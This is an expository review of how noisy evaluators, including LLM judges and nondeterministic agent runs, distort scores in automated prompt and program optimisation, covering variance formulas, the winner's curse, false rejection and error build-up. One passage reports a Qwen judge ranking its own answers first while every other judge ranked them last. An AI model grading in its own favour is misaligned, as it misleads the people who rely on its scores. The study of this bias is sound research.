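# Noisy evaluators in automated prompt and program optimisation, and the repeated estimation of scores

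## How optimisers use scores to improve prompts and programs

Automated prompt and program optimisation uses a language model to improve text that controls software. The text may be program code or a prompt, which is the instructions a language model receives before it starts work. The optimising model proposes a changed version, an automatic test scores it, and the score determines whether the change is kept. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) call this method generative optimisation in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*.

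The first automatic prompt searches predate today's chatbots. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, mined and paraphrased text to find better wordings for factual queries, and raised accuracy on LAMA, a test of factual recall, from 31.1% to 39.6%. A year later Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, picked trigger words using a model's gradients, which show which word swaps would make the right answer more probable. The resulting prompts worked but were gibberish. The best template for judging film reviews included the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

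Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used a language model to write the prompts. The model generated instructions that might have produced a few worked examples, and the method kept the instruction that scored highest. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, added a step in which the model writes a criticism of the current prompt's mistakes and then edits the prompt to fix them. Many later optimisers work in roughly this way.

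*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 53 deployed AI agents and found that 9% used a prompt optimiser, while 79% used prompts that people wrote by hand or with a model's help.

### One round of the loop

One of the cases on which *POLCA* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested its optimiser was a customer-service agent for an online shop. The tasks come from tau-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays a customer with a goal (*J-tau*, 2026). The agent must resolve the customer's request in conversation, calling tools and following the shop's policy. A conversation scores 1 if the agent resolves the request and 0 otherwise. The optimiser may change only a block of extra instructions at the end of the agent's prompt. This block initially contains only an introductory line.

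A round might go as follows. The agent handles two customers with its current instructions and succeeds with the first. The second customer asks to exchange a keyboard, and the agent makes the exchange. The customer then mentions a lamp from the same order, but the exchange tool accepts only one call per order, so the request fails. The average score is 0.5. The optimiser passes the transcripts, the scores and the current instructions to a language model and asks for a better version. The model adds a line telling the agent to collect every item the customer wants to exchange before it calls the tool. With the new line in place the agent repeats the same two tasks, resolves both and scores 1.0. Since 1.0 beats 0.5, the new instructions replace the old ones and the next round starts from them. (Ren and colleagues print the instructions that one of their searches produced, a list of well over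 a dozen rules, and a rule very like this one is among them.)

Each version of the instructions is a candidate. The incumbent is the candidate that new proposals must currently beat. The evaluator assigns the scores, and can be a test, a simulated environment or another language model acting as judge.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write the round down for several proposals at once. From the incumbent c the model draws K candidates, and the evaluator scores all of them on the same n tasks as the incumbent. The measured gain of candidate k is

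gain(k) = (1/n) × Σ [ r(c_k, x_i) − r(c, x_i) ], summed over the tasks x_1 to x_n,

where r is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. The common "greedy" rule takes the candidate with the largest measured gain and keeps it if that gain is above zero.

The rule for accepting candidates matters because most proposals are bad. Hu and Tang let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 further tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and a frontier model may well propose better changes. Still, scores would have fallen in all of their settings if the loop had accepted every rewrite.

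### What changes, and what comes back

The same loop can revise code and finished answers as well as instructions. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user marks blocks in a code file, and a language model rewrites only those blocks, up to hundreds of lines. *Meta-Harness* (2026) revises an agent's harness, the code around a language model that determines what information reaches it and what it can do. Its proposer is a coding agent that can search the files of earlier attempts. When Ren and colleagues optimise translations of Python programs into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, each candidate is a complete Lean program that serves as the finished answer, with no separate agent to run.

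An engineer has to choose what the optimiser may change and where it starts, and the right choice is hard to guess. Nie and colleagues gave an optimiser the same machine-learning task either as one function or as a pipeline of several. In one prediction contest, the best pipeline beat 86.6% of human leaderboard entries and the best single function beat 72.7%. In another, the single function did better, beating 75.6% of entries compared with the pipeline's 54.6%.

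Evaluators often return text along with the score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) feeds the proposer compiler errors and lists of failed criteria, which give far more information about what to fix than a score of zero alone. The text helps only with writing the next candidate, because the optimisers described here choose between candidates by comparing their scores.

### The expected score

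The number that ought to decide is a candidate's expected score, written mu: the average it would get over unlimited tasks, runs and gradings. Ren and colleagues define it as a nested average, which amounts to

mu(c) = E_task [ E_run [ E_grading [ score ] ] ],

where E stands for an average. The innermost average covers repeated gradings of a single output, since a language model acting as judge may give the same answer 0.7 today and 0.8 tomorrow. The middle one covers repeated runs of the candidate on a single task, and the outermost covers all the tasks the candidate will meet, in proportion to how often they come up.

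Suppose half of the shop's customers want a simple exchange, which the agent handles correctly in 90% of runs, and half want something complicated, which it handles correctly in 30%. If the evaluator never errs, mu is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

An optimiser never observes our agent's mu of 0.6 directly. According to *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026), prompt optimisers mostly maximise an average over a finite set of examples, which is an estimate of mu. If we test our agent on two randomly drawn customers, its average score is 1 in 36% of cases, 0.5 in 48% and 0 in 16%. Testing on more customers would bring the average closer to mu, but a single conversation can take minutes, and every new candidate needs new conversations. Many optimisers therefore score candidates on a minibatch, a small sample of tasks drawn for one round.

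Ren and colleagues call the general problem stochastic generative optimisation. It involves a program with a changeable part, a starting version of that part, the set of possible versions, a distribution of tasks, an evaluator whose scores and comments may vary by chance, and a language model that proposes new versions. A proposal may not improve on the version it replaces. The budget is usually counted in metric calls, each of which is one evaluation of one candidate on one task. The aim is to find a procedure that returns, within the budget, a candidate whose mu is as high as possible on average over all these sources of chance.

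Prompt and program optimisation resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The gambler can see all the machines from the start, but here a candidate does not exist until the language model writes it. What the model writes depends on the scores and feedback it has just received, so a score also influences which candidates are created.

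### Selection sets and held-out tasks

The selection set contains the tasks whose scores determine which candidates the optimiser keeps. Papers usually call it the validation or development set. Held-out tasks are tasks the optimiser never uses to propose or select candidates.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate data to propose, select and test prompts. It divides 100, 200 or 300 examples into two equal halves. The proposer reads wrong answers from one half, the optimiser selects the best rewrite by its score on the other, and a separate test set is used only after a single prompt has been chosen. In 2020, Shin and colleagues had already chosen prompts on development data and reported results on other data. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) similarly chooses the optimised harness on validation tasks and compares it with the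 original on a common test set.

In the customer-service experiment of Ren and colleagues, the same ten tasks were used to find failures and to choose the winning instructions. Those instructions show why testing on other tasks is also necessary. One rule gives the agent a model sentence that opens "Okay, Yusuf, now that I've verified your identity", and another says that the shop currently has ten T-shirt options available. Both look like leftovers from particular training conversations. They may do no harm on the ten tasks, and the T-shirt count may even help on one of them, but most customers have other names and the stock will change. Measuring the score on those ten tasks more carefully would not reveal this problem.

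### Three decisions from one kind of number

Optimisers use scores to choose which candidates to build on, which to keep, and which one to return at the end. In the keyboard-and-lamp round, a single comparison settled all three choices because the loop held only one candidate at a time. Larger systems make these choices separately. Pryzant and colleagues keep the four best prompts after every round, build on all four, and return the highest scorer of the last round. Zhou and colleagues drop weak instructions after testing them on random subsets of the examples, and use the full set only for the few that remain. GEPA uses scores on a minibatch to choose whether to add a rewrite to the pool, and scores on the selection set to choose which members of the pool to build on and which to return.

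Mistakes in these decisions have different consequences. Building on a poor candidate wastes a round, but the optimiser can choose again in the next one. Dropping a good candidate is permanent in a search like that of Pryzant and colleagues, which never revisits discarded prompts. If the optimiser returns the wrong candidate, users get it even if the search found a better one.

The simplest way to sort existing methods is by how much they keep. Sequential revision keeps only the latest version and rewrites it repeatedly. Methods with an evolving pool, such as GEPA, keep several candidates at once and let them compete. Program archives, such as AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve, store programs and their scores in a database, then draw on it for a program to change and others to serve as inspiration. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48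 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years. POLCA, by Ren and colleagues, also stores many candidates and continues to measure the promising ones.

Ren and colleagues also prove that remembering the best candidate can save an optimiser many rounds. Assume that scores are exact and that the proposer has a probability of at least δ of finding a clearly better candidate from any candidate below the top. Let N be the number of such improvements needed to reach the top. If every failed rewrite can send sequential revision back to the start, it needs N successes in a row, which takes (δ^−N − 1)/(1 − δ) rounds on average. An optimiser that always builds on its best candidate so far needs only N successes in total, which takes N/δ rounds on average. With N = 5 and δ = 0.2, sequential revision takes 3,905 rounds and the optimiser that keeps its best candidate takes 25.

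That is a worst case for sequential revision, since in practice a failed rewrite rarely destroys all earlier progress. The assumption of exact scores is a bigger problem. An optimiser can build on its best candidate only if it can identify it, and scores from two conversations, or even ten, may well favour the wrong candidate.

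## Where the noise in a score comes from

Ren and colleagues define mu as an average over tasks, runs and gradings, and a score from only ten conversations can differ from mu because of chance in any of the three. The ten customers may have easier requests than usual. The agent may do better than usual, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If an LLM judge grades the conversations, it may give higher grades than it usually would.

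Some applications have only one of these sources of chance. Suppose an LLM judge rates a finished program for readability. The optimiser samples no tasks and nothing has to run, so if the rating changes between two gradings, the judge is the only possible cause. For the shop agent, Ren and colleagues count two sources, the sampling of customers and the agent's own randomness. (The simulated customer's replies also vary from run to run.)

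MindEval, a benchmark for mental-health support, has all three sources of noise. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) used it to study judges. The benchmark has 50 scenarios. In each, the tested model holds a ten-turn session with a simulated patient, and an LLM judge grades the session from 1 to 5. A different choice of scenarios, a second session with the same patient or a second grading of the same session could each change the result.

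### The variance of an average score

A single score can be written as a sum:

score = mu + T + R + G.

T is how much easier or harder than average the sampled task is for this candidate, R is the chance variation from the run, and G is the chance variation from the grading. Each averages zero, and their variances (their average squared sizes) are σ²_task, σ²_run and σ²_grade.

Suppose the evaluator draws n tasks at random, runs the candidate m times on each, and grades every output q times. The average score then contains n independent values of T, n·m of R and n·m·q of G. Averaging N independent values divides their variance by N, and the variances of unrelated terms add up, so

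Var(average score) = σ²_task / n + σ²_run / (n·m) + σ²_grade / (n·m·q).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured average typically is from mu. Zhu and colleagues prove a version for several judges, with an extra term for differences between the judges.

An earlier version of the shop agent resolves 70% of simple requests and 10% of complicated ones. Both kinds are equally common, so its mean pass rate, mu, is 0.4. The pass rate on every task is 0.3 away from that mean, so the variance between tasks is 0.3² = 0.09. A run on a simple request has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and a run on a complicated one has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the average variance within tasks is 0.15. If the evaluator makes no errors, the grading term is zero.

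| Measurement | Conversations | Variance of the average | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run on each of ten tasks | 10 | 0.09/10 + 0.15/10 = 0.024 | 0.155 |
| Ten runs on each of the same ten tasks | 100 | 0.09/10 + 0.15/100 = 0.0105 | 0.102 |
| One run on each of 100 fresh tasks | 100 | 0.09/100 + 0.15/100 = 0.0024 | 0.049 |

The last two measurements use the same number of runs, but the fresh tasks halve the error. Repeats on the same ten tasks can never bring it below √(0.09/10), or about 0.095, because they don't reduce the first term of the formula. If seven of the ten customers happen to have simple requests, more runs will bring the average closer to 0.52, the agent's true pass rate on those ten customers, rather than to its mu of 0.4.

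Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how quickly the benefit of repeated runs shrinks when tasks' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. Unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds.

Regrading old outputs helps even less, because it reduces only the last term, the grading noise. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variance from generating new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from regrading old ones, depending on the model. That benchmark uses a panel of three strong judges, which averages out some of the grading noise, so grading might account for a larger share of the variance with a single judge.

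### Scoring two candidates on the same tasks

An optimiser mostly needs to know which of two candidates is better, and for that it can do better than measure each one separately. If candidates A and B both attempt the same n tasks once, the variance of the difference between their averages is

Var(average_A − average_B) = [ σ²_A + σ²_B − 2 × Cov(A, B) ] / n,

where σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of a single score. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two candidates tend to succeed on the same tasks. An easy set of customers then raises both averages, and the subtraction removes the shared luck. If each candidate gets its own random tasks, the covariance is zero and nothing cancels.

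The improved agent from the previous section resolves 90% of simple requests and 30% of complicated ones, and its true score is 0.2 higher than that of the agent above. A single score has variance 0.24 for either agent, and the covariance between their scores on the same task is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With ten tasks and one run on each, the standard error of the difference is 0.22 on separate tasks and 0.17 on shared ones. Sharing tasks reduces the error modestly, but it is still nearly as large as the true difference. With ten runs on each task, the standard error is 0.145 on separate tasks and 0.055 on shared ones.

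Repeats help so much on shared tasks because the improved agent is better by exactly 0.2 on both kinds of request. The choice of customers therefore doesn't affect the difference, and more repeats can keep reducing the noise without reaching a floor. Real rewrites are rarely so uniform. If a new instruction makes the agent handle exchanges better but refunds worse, the difference depends on which customers the optimiser drew, and repeats can't reduce that part of the noise.

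Evidence from existing benchmarks suggests that this floor is often low. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when both models answered the same questions, the noise from generating answers usually exceeded the noise from sampling questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the difference between two models typically has a standard error of 6 percentage points if their scores are treated as independent. Either pairing the scores by question or averaging many answers per question lowers it to 4 points, and doing both lowers it to 1 or 2.

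Many optimisers already compare candidates on the same tasks. The gain formula of Hu and Tang subtracts the incumbent's score task by task, and Ren and colleagues score new candidates on the same minibatch as the candidates they came from. How much this helps inside a search is less clear. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, replayed 24 finished searches in which every candidate had a score on all 300 tasks. After the first ten candidates, their simulated evaluator used only 60 tasks per candidate. They checked how often it correctly ordered two candidates whose full scores differed by at most 0.03, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right for 64.9% of pairs when all candidates shared one random set of tasks, and for 62.6% when each had its own. When Luo and colleagues chose tasks on which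 candidates tended to differ, it was right for 73.2% of pairs with a shared set and 67.4% with separate sets. Sharing probably helped less because the statistical model used to estimate the scores already allows for the difficulty of each task.

### How often LLM judges change their verdicts

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) separated the judge's noise from variation in the answers by storing the answers of ten models and having four judges compare each one with a fixed reference answer ten times. The judges ran at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next token. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two gradings of the same pair disagreed 4.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 9.7%.

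The disagreement behind these averages is concentrated in a minority of comparisons. The Gemini judge gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons, and in the rest about two in five pairs of gradings disagreed. Ayyagari thinks the unstable comparisons are mostly close calls, though ambiguous prompts could also make verdicts unstable. An optimiser that compares a prompt with a light rewrite of it will produce many close calls.

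Over 500 prompts, most of the judge's noise averaged out, and no model went from beating the reference to losing to it. Ayyagari also estimated how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in the Gemini judge's ranking could not be reliably ordered. The limited number of prompts alone left six pairs unresolved, the judge's randomness alone left three, and the two together still left six. In that setting, the sampling of prompts added more uncertainty to the ranking than the judge's randomness did.

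Other studies report much less stable judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, and on one question 56% did (ties were allowed, so this can exceed half). Yagubyan deliberately picked answers of similar quality and shuffled which came first, and both choices raise the average. GPT-4o-mini tends to prefer the first answer, so some of its verdicts changed because the order did. On average, 11 verdicts were enough for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

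The amount of noise also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each and measured the agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance; 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement. When the judges decided whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), by contrast, judges of agent behaviour had an alpha above 0.70 on nearly every criterion. They were most consistent on concrete criteria such as efficient execution, at 0.93, and less consistent on the quality of the agent's plan.

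Small inconsistencies in grading still matter when candidates have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 outputs per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the size of the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

### How much identical agent runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of run noise in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran each of twelve coding-agent configurations ten times on the whole of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Automated tests decide whether an agent has resolved an issue, and the issues were the same every time, so nearly all the variation comes from the runs. The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median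 standard deviation was 1.5 points.

The standard deviation is only 1.5 points because each score is an average over 500 tasks. By the variance formula, the same agents' scores on ten similar tasks would have a standard deviation of roughly 11 points from run noise alone, about seven times as large. The 1.5 points correspond to a variance within tasks of about 0.11, so the 0.15 in the shop example is plausible.

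One agent, DeepSWE-preview, resolved 34.4% of issues on average. Given five attempts at each issue, it would resolve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. On more than a third of the issues, it would succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a test with 80% power at the usual 5% level needs about nine runs of the full benchmark per agent to detect a true improvement of 2 points, and about 36 to detect an improvement of 1 point.

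Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate business software, and it resets the environment to the same starting state before every run. On one task, a single model's score ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs. This example was chosen to illustrate the problem, and other models failed in the same way every time.

Scores for short answers can vary much less from run to run than scores for agent runs. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn chat questions, Zhu and colleagues estimated that generating a new answer added essentially zero variance for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent takes many steps, and an early difference can change all the later ones.

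### Whether temperature zero removes the variation

A model at temperature 0 often returns different text for the same prompt, though in principle it should not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the main cause to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with load, can change the order in which the server adds numbers for each request. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

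The company's engineers asked a Qwen 3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test, the best version of this fix slowed a job from the usual 26 seconds to 42.

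For agents, temperature 0 on ordinary servers did not make scores more stable. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended settings. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and resolved the issue. Temperature 0 can also lower an agent's performance. DeepSWE-preview's pass rate with one of the two scaffolds fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

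Yagubyan found that judges changed fewer verdicts at temperature 0, though some still changed. Steadier judges are not necessarily more accurate, however. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared their judges with human labels on the summary task, using an accuracy measure that weights both labels equally. Qwen 3 scored 79.4% on a single ordinary run, 79.2% with sampling switched off, and 80.6% by majority vote over three ordinary runs. The other two judges showed the same pattern, with gains of about 2.5 points from the majority vote.

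Miller gives a mathematical reason not to lower the sampling temperature. In the example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. At the normal temperature, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question is either always right or always wrong. The variance within questions falls to zero, but the variance between them rises to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, and repeating it no longer reduces the noise, whereas repeats at the normal temperature could remove up to two thirds of the variance.

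### Noise and bias

Noise is chance variation of a score around its average, and averaging more measurements reduces it. Averaging does not remove bias, which is a systematic error of the evaluator.

Ayyagari's rankings include a clear case of noise: on AlpacaEval 2, the Gemini judge ranked Llama 4 Maverick above Llama 3.3 70B in six of ten identical re-runs and below it in four. More gradings would establish which model this judge ranks higher more often on those prompts.

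Qwen 2.5 7B's grading of its own answers is an example of bias. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and grade one another. Qwen's grades put it in a tie for first place, while each of the other four judges put it last. Collecting more grades from Qwen would not remove this bias.

The extra term in the formula of Zhu and colleagues shows how large such errors can be next to the noise. For GPT-5.2's answers on MT-Bench, their estimates imply a standard error of about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale from questions, answers and grading noise together, but individual judges typically sit about 0.58 points above or below the panel's average. Using 100 times as many questions would reduce the standard error to 0.013 without changing the judges' offsets. The 0.58 figure also understates the possible bias, because an error common to all five judges would shift the panel's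 average too.

Mu is the average of the scores the evaluator gives, so it includes any bias the evaluator has. More measurements bring a score closer to mu, whether or not mu reflects the quality an engineer cares about. Consistency is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports how often a judge repeats its score separately from how well it agrees with people.

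Whether an error averages out also depends on what the optimiser resamples. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats tasks, prompt wordings and repeated runs as random, so their effects shrink as an evaluator samples more of them. The model, temperature and scoring method are fixed within one evaluation, and their effects shrink only if the evaluator averages over several choices of each. The error from sampling only ten customers averages out as long as the optimiser keeps drawing new customers. If it uses the same ten for the whole search, that error stays in every score, however often it repeats the conversations.

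## Why the best single score is misleading

Suppose an optimiser writes 20 new prompts for the shop agent, and each resolves 40% of requests, the same as the incumbent. The optimiser scores each prompt once, on ten tasks drawn afresh for that prompt. Each prompt resolves four tasks on average, so none of the 20 scores is biased, but the highest of them will average about 6.9 out of ten.

A single prompt has only a 5.5% chance of resolving seven or more of its ten tasks. With 20 prompts, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.945^20, or 68%. Adding up the corresponding chances for every possible score gives the average of the highest:

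E[highest score] = Σ [ 1 − P(one score < k)^20 ], summed over k = 1 to 10, which is 6.9.

On new customers, the winning prompt would again resolve 40% of requests. The winner's curse is the upward error in the measured score of a candidate chosen because it scored highest. Here the winning prompt gains 0.29 over the incumbent on the selection set but would gain nothing on held-out tasks, so the selection set overstates the gain by the full 0.29.

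The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. The effect doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) makes clear. Let b be the candidate with the best measured score and t the candidate that is truly best. Then

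measured(b) − mu(b) ≥ measured(b) − mu(t) ≥ measured(t) − mu(t).

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher mu than t, and the right one holds because no candidate has a higher measured score than b. The last expression averages zero because the choice of t does not depend on the measurements. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more.

### How large the overstatement is

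Suppose the true scores of K candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each measurement adds normal noise with standard deviation e. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²), and the share of their variance that reflects real differences is h² = s²/σ². From these assumptions Hu and Tang derive

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ_K,

where κ_K is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of K measured scores lies σ × κ_K above the candidates' mean on average. Only the share h² of that lead is real, because the rest is noise that will not recur. (The symbol comes from animal breeding, where h² is heritability and the same calculation predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.)

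For the 20 useless prompts, h² is zero, σ is √(0.24/10) = 0.155 and κ_20 is 1.87. The product of σ and κ_20 is 0.29, which agrees with the exact calculation above.

Real candidates usually differ in their true rates, so the table adds a case in which the rates of the 20 prompts vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| True rates of the 20 prompts | Tasks per prompt | Winner's measured score | Winner's true rate | Overstatement |
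| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.4 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All 0.4 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Varying around 0.4 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Varying around 0.4 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, but slowly, because κ_K rises only from 1.03 for four candidates to 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 200 useless prompts instead of 20, the highest score would average 8.2 out of ten. This is not a reason to write fewer prompts, because when candidates truly differ, the winner's real lead, h² × σ × κ_K, grows by the same factor as the overstatement.

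Using ten times as many tasks reduces the noise, which cuts the overstatement to about a third for the identical prompts and about a sixth for the varying ones. It falls further for the varying prompts because, with less noise, their real differences have more influence on which one wins.

The overstatement is largest when the true scores are close together. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are a distance Δ apart and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. When Δ is 0, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. When Δ is 1, the error is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and when Δ is 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (These errors come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the paper (2007), because a mistake in the original simulation had made most of them too small.)

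Candidates may also tend to succeed on the same tasks. Scoring them all on one shared set of tasks then reduces the overstatement, because luck that affects every score equally doesn't help any one candidate win. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the estimates are independent, at least one is too high in 75% of cases, and the analyst picks it. If they always match, the chosen estimate is too high in 50% of cases and correct on average. Rewrites of a single prompt fall between these two cases. In Hu and Tang's runs, 44 to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain was specific to the candidate, and all candidates in a round shared the rest.

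Hu and Tang tested the formula by choosing the best of four rewrites on a few tasks and scoring it again on other tasks. With 16 tasks, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites was real, depending on the setting, and the formula predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points. For the first accepted rewrites in 72 real loops, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 tasks, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. A version of the formula predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The predictions matched only on average, and those for single settings were sometimes off by 4 to 6 points. Hu and Tang also found overstatement in the validation scores of the prompt optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2.

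### A wrong score and a wrong choice

A large overstatement doesn't always mean a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in the winner's score from regret, which is the true score of the best candidate minus the true score of the chosen one. With 20 identical prompts, the overstatement is 0.29 but the regret is zero, because every choice is equally good. With the varying prompts and ten tasks each, the best prompt's true score averages 0.59 and the winner's averages 0.50, so the regret is 0.09, compared with an overstatement of 0.24.

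In simulations of controlled experiments, Berman and colleagues found that picking the option with the highest average gave the lowest regret whenever the options differed. An optimiser that has measured all candidates equally often may therefore be right to choose the top scorer, but that score is not a reliable estimate of the candidate's performance. Statistical methods such as the one in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can give a more reliable estimate after the search, but the optimiser needs better measurements to make a better choice.

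### False rejection

A false rejection occurs when the optimiser discards a better candidate because its score was low by chance. Suppose a new prompt resolves 50% of requests, the current prompt resolves 40%, and each gets ten independent trials. The new prompt scores higher 59% of the time, ties 16% of the time, and scores lower 25% of the time. An optimiser that accepts only higher scores will discard the better prompt about 41% of the time. With 100 trials each, this falls to about 9%.

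Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the optimiser requires a lead of at least two tasks out of ten, the chance that it discards the better prompt rises from 41% to 59%, while the chance that it accepts a prompt that is worse by the same margin falls from 25% to 13%. Running more trials reduces both errors.

False rejections are also harder to notice than overstated scores. Testing the final prompt on held-out tasks will show that its score was too high, but not that the search discarded a better prompt earlier.

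### How errors build up over a search

When a lucky candidate becomes the incumbent, the language model revises it to write the next candidates, which start with its flaws. Suppose the incumbent resolves 50% of requests, one rewrite in five raises this to 60%, and the other four lower it to 40%. One in five is within the range that Hu and Tang measured after the first rewrite. The incumbent and the rewrite it is compared with both get new trials in every round.

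With ten trials each, the loop accepts 59% of the good rewrites and 25% of the bad ones. Bad rewrites are four times as common, so 63% of the accepted changes do harm, and the average round lowers the agent's true rate by 0.8 percentage points. With 100 trials each and the same mix of rewrites, the loop accepts 91% of the good ones and 7% of the bad ones. In that case, 23% of the accepted changes do harm, and the average round raises the true rate by 1.3 points.

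The optimiser's log shows nothing wrong in either case, because the optimiser accepts a rewrite only when the measured gain is positive. Hu and Tang calculate that, even with one candidate per round, a rewrite that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error of the measurement looks better about 16% of the time. In those cases its measured gain is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. They also prove that if every candidate is worse than the incumbent by the same amount, and each round uses new tasks, performance falls on average while every accepted change shows a gain. Drawing more candidates per round speeds up the decline, because one of them is then more likely to beat the incumbent by chance.

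In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) observed something similar when another model repeatedly rewrote the system prompts of small Qwen models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). The loop compared prompts on the same 40 problems in every round, and ZayxShawn checked each accepted change on 120 others. When no large improvement was available, the loop still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them brought no improvement on the other problems. The most fragile model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. A check on 120 problems is too coarse to classify small changes reliably, but 13 to 21 accepted changes per run is still a high number when there was little to gain.

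The loss of accuracy may be less general than the useless changes. Hu and Tang saw accuracy decline in three exploratory runs on sorting bank customers' questions, then planned a larger test in advance. In eight new runs with 16 selection tasks, the score on those tasks rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is well within the noise.

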